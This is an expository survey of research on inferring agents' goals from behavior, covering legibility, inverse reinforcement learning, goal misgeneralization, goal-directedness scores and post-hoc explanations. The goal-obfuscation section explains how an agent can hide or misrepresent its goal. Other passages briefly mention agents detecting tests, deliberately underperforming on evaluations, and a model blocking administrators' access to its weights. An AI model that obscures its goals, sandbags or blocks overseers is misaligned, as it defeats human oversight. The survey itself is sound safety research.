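Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. In one part of the study, participants rated how well each movement matched what they had imagined. On a seven-point scale, they rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones. In the other part, participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers earned higher scores. Participants scored 6.75 with the legible movements and 5.73 with the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

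The theory's prediction about expectations also failed for HERB, as people did not expect its direct reach any more than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. A robot can exploit an observer's expectations only if it has an accurate model of them, and a cost function that matches what people expect of a dot on a screen may not match what they expect of a robot with arms.

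### When the real goal isn't on the observer's list

The grid calculation has a more serious weakness. Suppose the agent's real goal is C at (−3,6), directly above A, and the observer has never considered C. One of the agent's shortest routes to C takes nine moves, three left and then six up, and passes through A.

After three moves, the observer is 99.8% sure that the agent is going to A. The agent is taking an efficient route to its own goal, C, and has done nothing to mislead them. But because C isn't on the observer's list of possible goals, they are confident in the wrong answer for seven moves. If they had included C, they would have given A and C about 50% each until the agent reached A, then raised C to 88% when it took its next step up.

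A person watching would probably notice the mistake when the agent walked past A, but the formula's result doesn't change. When the agent arrives at C, its extra cost is 4 for A and 10 for B. Both goals now fit badly, but the formula only compares the listed goals with one another. The difference between them is still 6, so the probability of A is still 0.998.

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They allow the observer's set of possible goals to omit the real one, as long as there is some mapping between the two. They make a similar point about explicable and predictable plans, where an agent may do what the observer expects and reach the expected goal while "really doing something else". A high legibility score therefore shows that the observer will pick the intended goal from a particular list, but not that the list is complete.

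The same weakness can cause a planner to choose bad paths, because the formula can give a high score to a path that is poor for the true goal but even worse for the alternative. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that a robot that maximizes the score without limit may swing out further and further. They therefore limited how inefficient a path could be, and tested seven levels of exaggeration with 297 people. Moderate exaggeration made the goal clearer than a direct path did, but further exaggeration did not make it any clearer. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then guessed the goal. They were more confident after a moderate swing than after an extreme one, and people who saw the extreme swing were more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object.

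*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* adds this "neither" to the mathematics. Along with the models of the agent that the observer has in mind, there is an extra model, M₀, which stands for "something I don't know about". It treats the agent as random and gives every behavior the same small probability. The observer starts with little belief in M₀ and turns to it when nothing else fits. All three properties then follow from one process of Bayesian updating:

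- Explicability is proportional to the total probability of all models except M₀, after the observer has seen the behavior. The observer isn't surprised if at least one familiar model accounts for it.
- Legibility is proportional to the total probability of the models, other than M₀, that have the agent's true goal.
- Predictability is proportional to the probability that the completion the observer expects is the one the agent has planned.

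This would help the observer on the grid. For example, we can give "something else" a constant weight of 0.01 and weight A and B by exp(−extra cost) as before. The probability of "something else" is then 1% when the agent reaches A, 7% one step later and 35% at C. The observer still doesn't know the goal, but has begun to doubt that it is A.

The unified account also implies that inexplicable behavior can't be legible, whereas under earlier methods it can. Suppose an office robot fetches either coffee or mail and can't turn back. If it takes a strange, roundabout path that makes the mail unreachable, these methods treat the path as strong evidence for coffee. In an experiment, one group of people recruited online saw such a path and another group saw a more natural one. Participants were told that the robot might have other tasks, and the scene had an added plant and trash bin. Of the 30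 people whose answers were kept for the strange path, 27 said that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. For the natural path, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee. This suggests that an agent should choose the clearest of the plans that people would find reasonable.

Two smaller studies tested other predictions about explicability. In the first, 22 people rated, from 0 to 10, how surprising they found the same kind of detour on two maps. The average rating was 8.2 when the map offered many better routes and 7.6 when it offered fewer. People seem to judge a plan partly by the alternatives the agent passed up, although the difference was only just statistically significant. The second study tested whether a path that fits two goals is as unsurprising as a path that fits one. Average surprise was 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale, with about 30 people in each group, and the difference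 wasn't significant. The researchers take this as support for their account, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

### Hiding a goal with the same mathematics

Chakraborti and colleagues describe goal obfuscation as the inverse of legibility. An agent makes its plan legible by minimizing the number of goals that fit what an observer sees, and hides its goal by maximizing that number. Plan obfuscation is likewise the inverse of predictability, because the agent tries to leave as many possible completions of its plan as it can.

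On the grid, an agent bound for A can hide its goal by going straight up. The observer considers A and B equally likely for four of the seven moves, and the route is no longer than the legible one. The agent can also mislead the observer by stepping right first, which raises the observer's probability for B to 0.88 and adds two moves to the route. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* scores the two strategies separately. The obfuscation score increases with the entropy of the observer's beliefs, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the possibilities, while the deception score increases as the observer's probability for the true model falls.

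An observer with a copy of the agent's planning program can run it with each candidate goal and see which one produces the behavior they saw. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan "secure" if the observer would see the same thing whichever of those goals was real. Sreedharan and colleagues consider a robot with two observers, one friendly and one hostile, who each see different parts of what it does. The robot must balance what it reveals to the friendly observer against what it hides from the hostile one.

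Observers can't tell from behavior alone whether it is leading them to a true conclusion or a false one. Suppose an observer hasn't considered a robot's true model, and the robot acts in line with a model the observer has considered. Its behavior is explicable, but by the formula above it is also as deceptive as possible, because the observer gives the true model a probability of zero. The researchers who proposed the formula suggest that this may be no worse than a white lie if the aim is to make cooperation easier. They also suggest a stricter rule, under which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what people expect.

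When an agent has planned to be legible, its behavior shows that it or its designer chose to communicate a goal, but not that the agent actually has that goal. Efficient behavior can also look legible by accident, as with the agent on its way to C, so an observer may not be able to tell whether anyone meant to communicate a goal.

### Legible behavior in learned agents

Most early methods required researchers to specify the task, the goals and a measure of efficiency by hand. Persiani and Hellström reduce this work by using standard planning software as the simulated observer. For each candidate goal, the software finds the most efficient plan overall and the most efficient plan that includes the actions seen so far. If the two are about equally efficient, the actions are a reasonable way to pursue that goal. The method works for any task described in a common planning language, but some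 tasks offer much less scope for legible plans than others.

Recent research has also applied the idea to agents that learn their policies. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, report an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent had to get through tunnels while avoiding obstacles and walking on cells of its own color as much as possible. It normally picks actions by their Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The researchers added a bonus for actions that would help an observer identify its policy:

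Q_legible(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · log P(true policy | s, a)

As α rose from 0 to 5, the agent spent less time on other colors and its legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but its rate of getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. The legibility score came from a simulated observer with the same structure as the agent, so the behavior might be less clear to people than it was to that observer.

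Robots could lose less efficiency by being expressive only when they need to be. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) began with a diffusion model, which produces a movement by gradually refining random noise. They left this model unchanged and trained small additional networks on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of their example movements. A geometric test selects one of the two styles based on whether another object lies in a zone where people might confuse it with the target.

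In simulated reaching tasks with ambiguous scenes, the robot kept further from the wrong object than the original model did (0.70 against 0.52 on a normalized scale), but its efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. In clear scenes, its efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80. It reached the target in more than 98% of runs. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot arm, but they used distance from the wrong object as a stand-in for legibility and left studies with human observers for later. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a robot whose legibility users can turn up or down, but it also relies on simulations without human participants. The lack of human testing is an important gap, given the trouble Dragan and Srinivasa had with HERB.

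Behavior is easier to make legible to artificial observers than to human ones, because designers can choose how artificial observers make inferences. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, a leader and a follower had to pick up items of food together in a set order. Only the leader knew the order, and the follower had to work it out from the leader's movements by Bayesian inference. In 250 simulations for each type of leader on each of seven grid sizes, teams with a legible leader finished at least as fast as those with an ordinary, efficient leader. A longer path for the leader can therefore save the team time if it lets the follower set off in the right direction sooner.

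Some researchers have used language models as the observer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can infer a goal from a few actions without special training. In one example, an agent puts block A on block S and then block C on block A, and the model correctly picks the goal that includes this stack. In another, the evidence is less distinctive, and the model gives every candidate goal the same score. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) examines whether language-model agents that reason about one another do so to the same depth, since earlier studies had found that deeper reasoning about others doesn't always help. An agent that plans around what its partner expects can go wrong if the partner is doing the same.

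A language-model agent's actions are harder to make legible because the planning methods need a list of candidate goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can make reasonable guesses about what drives an animal, such as food or escape, but researchers still disagree about which drives language models have, if any. The methods also assume that an agent acts efficiently on what it knows. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in grid worlds and found that the models often represented the state of the grid and the value of different actions more reliably than their behavior reflected. An observer using the formula above would take a wasted move as evidence of a different goal, when the model may have had the information it needed and failed to act on it.

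## How much can behavior alone reveal about an agent's goal?

The legibility formula assumes an efficient agent and a short list of possible goals. Without those assumptions, an observer trying to infer the goal from the actions usually finds that several goals fit.

### Inferring a reward from actions

In reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward and training produces a policy. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer who knows the environment and the policy tries to infer the reward. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to help machines learn skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems optimize.

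Their approach assumes that the agent acts optimally. A reward R then fits the observed policy π if the agent could never gain by switching to a different action:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each inequality excludes some rewards, but many usually remain. A reward of zero everywhere always remains, because it makes both sides of every inequality zero and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the remaining reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but nothing in the behavior shows that it picks the right reward.

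Different reward functions can explain the same behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated the differences that never affect behavior from those that affect it in some environments. If a designer doubles every reward, or adds five points to every state, the agent behaves exactly as before in any environment. Other reward functions fit the same behavior in one environment but would lead to different behavior elsewhere, so the observer can tell them apart by changing the environment.

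In their example, an agent on a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another cell, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The observer moves the walls and watches again. In one layout, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. If each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by 20%, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

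An observer with complete control over the environment could recover all the rewards in this way, except for their units and starting point:

- The observer offers the agent a choice between two states, keeps the preferred one, and repeats this with other pairs until only the best state is left. A similar search finds the worst state.
- For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
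- The observer adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the reward for this state is 1 − α.

One experiment can test many states at once, and each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty. For 100 states, about 24 experiments would be enough to measure every reward to within a thousandth.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally in every environment and keep the same reward throughout. The observer has to see what the agent would do in every state and be able to build any environment, even one where a single step leads from the bottom of the grid to the top. Amin and Singh called this level of control unrealistic and also studied observers who can only add or remove walls. They simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point and the others nothing. With a single maze,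 even the best method they tried misjudged some cell by more than 5 points on average. An observer who picks each new maze to exclude as many of the remaining rewards as possible needs only slightly more experiments than the optimal strategy.

Later research has relaxed some of these conditions. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices. How often such an agent picks an action depends on how much better that action is than the alternatives, so observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover its reward up to a constant. According to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), varying the environment at random, a practical way to train agents, can be extremely wasteful for inferring their rewards.

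### Agents that make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by its reward R and its *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π = p(R). The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only π has to infer both R and p.

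Without further assumptions, every possible reward fits, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the observed policy. Suppose an agent on the grid walks straight to B. At least four accounts explain its route equally well:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach B | It picks the best action for its goal |
| To avoid B | It picks the worst action for its goal |
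| Nothing | It follows this route whatever the reward |
| To perform exactly these actions | It picks whatever pays most immediately |

Observing an agent in new environments can't show whether it wants to reach B and always picks the best action, or wants to avoid B and always picks the worst. Either agent will walk to B in every maze the observer builds.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the account. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so "wants to avoid B and plans badly" is about as simple as "wants to reach B and plans well". A short program can also produce the last two accounts directly from the policy. These may even be simpler than the truth, since a true account of a person's preferences would have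 to include every quirk of their reasoning. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The claim that the true account is complex rests on examples like this, not on a proof. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. But the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on either point.

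People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behavior, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. Their paper concerns human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent with a policy. Someone who watches a program win a thousand games of chess can reasonably assume that it isn't trying to lose. A suitable assumption is harder to find for a language-model agent that represents the right move and then makes a different one.

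### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much such an observer can predict. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most utility, according to a *world model* of what causes what. They use this assumption to describe the agent's choices mathematically, without assuming anything about the computation inside it.

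They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the training environment. This might be reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error there. The observer sees the agent's situations, decisions and results in that environment, then has to predict its choices after something changes. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

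The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The system receives each patient's blood-pressure reading, which is either 0 or 1. In the table below, each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then treatment 1, where 1 means the patient gets better. The last two columns show what two possible world models predict if a second drug fixes everyone's reading at 1.

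| Patient type | Usual reading | Outcomes in training | Reading fixed at 1, model I | Reading fixed at 1, model II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Share who get better | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models match the training data perfectly, and a system with either one would choose treatment 1 in training. Once the second drug fixes the reading, a system with model I still chooses treatment 1, but a system with model II switches to treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with a reading of 1.

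The observer can still calculate how far the preference might go in either direction. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already had a reading of 1. Among them, treatment 1 helps one more type than treatment 0 does, which gives it an advantage of 0.2 across all patients. If the other 60% all did better with treatment 0, treatment 1's advantage would fall to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If they all did better with treatment 1, treatment 0's advantage would be −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's worst-case advantage were above zero. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either.

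Bellot and colleagues' first theorem turns this reasoning into a general test for changes that fix a variable at a known value. The observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative would beat it even under the assumptions about unseen cases that least favor the alternative. If no alternative would, one can always construct two models like those in the table that fit the same data but imply different best choices.

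The test is easier to pass if the new condition was already common in training. Suppose 80% of patients had a reading of 1, and treatment 1 had an advantage of 0.5 among them. These patients would contribute 0.4 to its overall advantage. The unseen 20% could reduce this by at most 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0. If treatment 0 were the dangerous option, this would be a useful safety guarantee, obtained without examining the system's internals.

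Observing the agent in more environments also narrows the range. An observer who knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, can't rule anything out. Small errors in the agent's beliefs weaken the predictions slightly. In one calculation, allowing its beliefs to differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure lowered one bound from −0.4 to −0.55 and the other from −0.8 to −0.88.

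Bellot and colleagues also found that an observer can partly infer from behavior how much harm an agent believes its decisions cause. In the medical example, their formula implies that the system expects treatment 1 to harm between 0% and 40% of all patients, where a harmed patient is one who would have got better only with treatment 0. But the observer can never establish whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, because any behavior is compatible with that belief.

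So far the observer has known what the agent is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a substitute, such as its own idea of health instead of the medical test its developers used. If the substitute is positive in at least 90% of cases where the test is, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

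### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that learned a substitute goal. In their best-known case, they trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

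When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them for something else. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent that gets stuck when the levels change also scores badly, but because its skills have failed. To distinguish the two failures, their formal definition counts a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward better than a fixed habit with no aim.

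In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions and the same score, so neither the score used in training nor the actions an observer would see could show which goal the agent had learned. This kind of failure is possible only if the training levels vary enough to teach general skills and some other goal goes along with the intended one during training but not later. The other goal is also often easier to learn than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they had but left them caring more about food and love.

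In other experiments, they found different kinds of substitute:

- An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though it could not use the extra keys.

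The agent in the coin experiment might have learned to go right, but it might also have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Further tests favored "go right", but they also showed that parts of the same agent had learned different things. The part that chose the moves seemed to have learned to go right, while the part used in training to estimate future reward had learned to value a location. A single as-if goal can therefore predict what an agent does without describing everything it has learned.

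More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then pursued coins anywhere. These fixes worked because the researchers already suspected that the coin's position was the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers let an agent keep learning in the new levels without telling it when it earned a reward, and it still learned to pursue the coin. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using a language model's feedback to correct agents that learn the wrong goal.

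In CoinRun, researchers could find the mistake by moving the coin. Arghal and colleagues argue that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because good behavior can also serve other goals. Tests reveal even less about an agent that can tell when it is being tested.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

Researchers can ask how well a proposed goal predicts what an agent does, instead of looking for the one true goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it.

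The calculation starts with a proposed goal and a set of hypothetical agents, one for each possible level of success at that goal, from the worst possible, through random, to perfect. Each agent behaves as randomly as it can for its level of success, to avoid unnecessary assumptions. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction from any of these agents, minus the accuracy of a random guess.

For example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting imagined agent also does so 80% of the time. Accuracy here means the average natural logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened:

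accuracy of the best prediction = 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50

accuracy of a random guess = ln 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, while one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 if nothing the agent does can affect the goal. The score can be higher in larger problems, which offer more chances to see evidence of a goal.

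Two of the accounts that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann reappear here. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. Any agent with a fixed policy also scores the maximum for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. The analyst therefore has to choose which outcomes count as possible goals. For instance, measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would mean little.

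The score also depends on which parts of the environment the agent visits. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. In CoinRun, a high score for "get the coin" on the training levels would not have predicted how the agent behaved on the later ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from those that only fit the original conditions, and that understanding a network's internal computation might eventually work better than any behavioral score. In 2024 they considered the behavioral approach more practical, although they had tried it only on small grids.

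MEG can also be low because an agent lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by asking how much of its ability an agent uses for a goal that someone has given it:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

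In one task, researchers asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained random error. The researchers tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully when building a tower. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, careful measurement would give 17.4 cm, and the model's towers average 16.6 cm. The model gained 1.6 cm over random towers, out of the 2.4 cm it would have gained by measuring carefully, so its score is 1.6 / 2.4, or 0.67.

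Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with up to five blocks. Most models didn't use their abilities fully, and often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

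This measure doesn't reveal a hidden goal, because the researchers supply the goal. A low score could mean that a model is pursuing something else, or that it has trouble combining skills it has separately. If a model deliberately did badly on the single-block test, the researchers would underestimate its ability, and the model would later seem more committed to the goal than it was.

### Objections to measuring goals at all

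Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well an analyst's model fits a system, and a different model could give a different score. They begin with cases where aimless and purposeful behavior look the same.

In one example, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, so random wandering works as well as a determined search. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score is zero here, because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed toward the cheese.

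MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The objection would be serious if they had presented the score as showing what the mouse wants. A hungry mouse and an indifferent one may behave identically in an empty maze, but adding cheese would let an observer tell them apart.

In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the result depends on how the analyst describes the situation. If only the mouse's final location matters, every policy does equally well, so the goal predicts the mouse's behavior no better than chance and MEG is again zero. If the analyst also counts how quickly the mouse arrives, some routes are better than others and the score can be positive. But these are different goals,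 so it isn't surprising that their scores differ.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' measure might handle such cases, since it compares an agent with what it is able to do. But in the black-hole case, the best possible performance is the same as random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which may be the most sensible result.

Their objection about how finely we describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. It may want to eat the cheese now or store it for later. We can always add another condition to the description, and the behavior we have seen often fits the description with or without it.

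An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty of inferring a goal from behavior. They rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a goal region, then made the region larger. The score for how strongly the agent's behavior indicated that it was pursuing the actual reward fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But the agent kept going to the nearest squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behavior better than the reward it was optimizing.

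Further experiments can separate two descriptions of an agent's goal if the descriptions predict different actions in an environment the observer can build. Langosco and colleagues did this by making an agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line. No set of experiments can exclude every possible refinement of a description, but a safety evaluator may not need to. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. An evaluator needs to know under what conditions the model would do this, but can leave other details of its goal unsettled.

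Most measures treat the agent as if it were alone. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. When one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can model these situations, but it requires further assumptions about how the agents reason, and the calculations quickly become too large.

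Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining an agent's internals doesn't settle what its goal is either. Different systems may pursue the same goal through different computations, so findings about one may not apply to another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse might get cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the networks were very simple and the classifiers saw only raw weights. The study didn't record the networks' activations, or alter them to see whether the behavior changed.

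Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues already make their score relative to a chosen set of outcomes, so the two sides are closer than they may seem. A score can depend on the analyst's choices and still be informative. For example, once researchers had decided to compare "go right" with "head for the wall", the CoinRun agent's behavior fit one better than the other.

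For safety testing, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations with people and other agents, and recording features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without first deciding what the agents want. They acknowledge that people keep changing how they use these systems, so a realistic simulation may not stay realistic. Because this approach relies on behavior, the limits that Bellot and colleagues found also apply to it. Two agents that behaved identically in every simulated run may still act differently in real use if it differs from the simulation in ways that affect their choices.

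## What does an after-the-fact explanation explain?

Because an agent's behavior usually fits several goals, an observer may ask why it acted as it did. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation from a *justification*, which gives reasons why the decision was correct but may have nothing to do with how the system reached it. A navigation app could justify a route as toll-free even if the program didn't use tolls to choose it.

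Most post-hoc methods aim to be faithful, and most explain one decision at a time.

### Ways to explain one decision

**LIME** imitates a model in the neighborhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* Suppose a model has classified an email as spam. LIME makes many copies of the email with random words removed and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few words, and those weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes:

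mismatch(f, g, w) + complexity(g)

Here f is the original model, and w sets how much each copy counts, based on its closeness to the original input. Because LIME chooses the copies at random, a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

**SHAP**, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. An input's share is the change in the output when that input joins the others, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for input j out of d inputs:

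Φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum covers every set J of inputs that leaves out j, and v(J) is the model's output when only the inputs in J have their actual values. The remaining inputs still need values, so an analyst might set them to a fixed baseline, such as zero, or average over the training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in the method.

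**Saliency maps** color each part of an image by how much it matters to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a label would change if pixel x changed slightly. Others blur or mask a small region and record how the output changes.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income". Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual *strong* if it is the smallest change that works and *weak* if it is any change that works. A strong counterfactual guarantees that any smaller change would leave the decision the same. The search programs used in practice can't guarantee this.

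### Two robots with the same explanation

Suppose two factory robots, the AND robot and the OR robot, take the same two inputs. The first input is 1 if the safety gate is closed and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if an operator is pressing the start button and 0 otherwise. The AND robot moves only when both inputs are 1, while the OR robot moves when at least one of them is 1.

One morning the gate is closed, the operator presses the button, and both robots move. An inspector applies SHAP to each robot, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. There are two orders in which the inputs can join:

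| Robot | Gate joins first | Button joins first | Average for gate | Average for button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Gate adds 0, button adds 1 | Button adds 0, gate adds 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | Gate adds 1, button adds 0 | Button adds 1, gate adds 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The calculation is correct in both cases, and the explanations are identical. But if someone opens the gate while the operator is pressing the button, the AND robot stops and the OR robot keeps moving.

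A different baseline would distinguish the two robots. If the inspector compares the morning's events with a situation where the gate is open and the operator is pressing the button, the gate gets 1 for the AND robot and 0 for the OR robot. But she has to suspect the gate already to choose that baseline, and then she could open it from a safe distance and watch.

An attribution therefore describes one decision relative to one baseline. It doesn't determine the policy, which also covers situations that haven't come up. It reveals even less about the goal, since many goals can produce the same policy.

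### Early tests of faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any explanation method should pass. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize them. If a saliency map depends on what the model has learned, it should look very different after either change.

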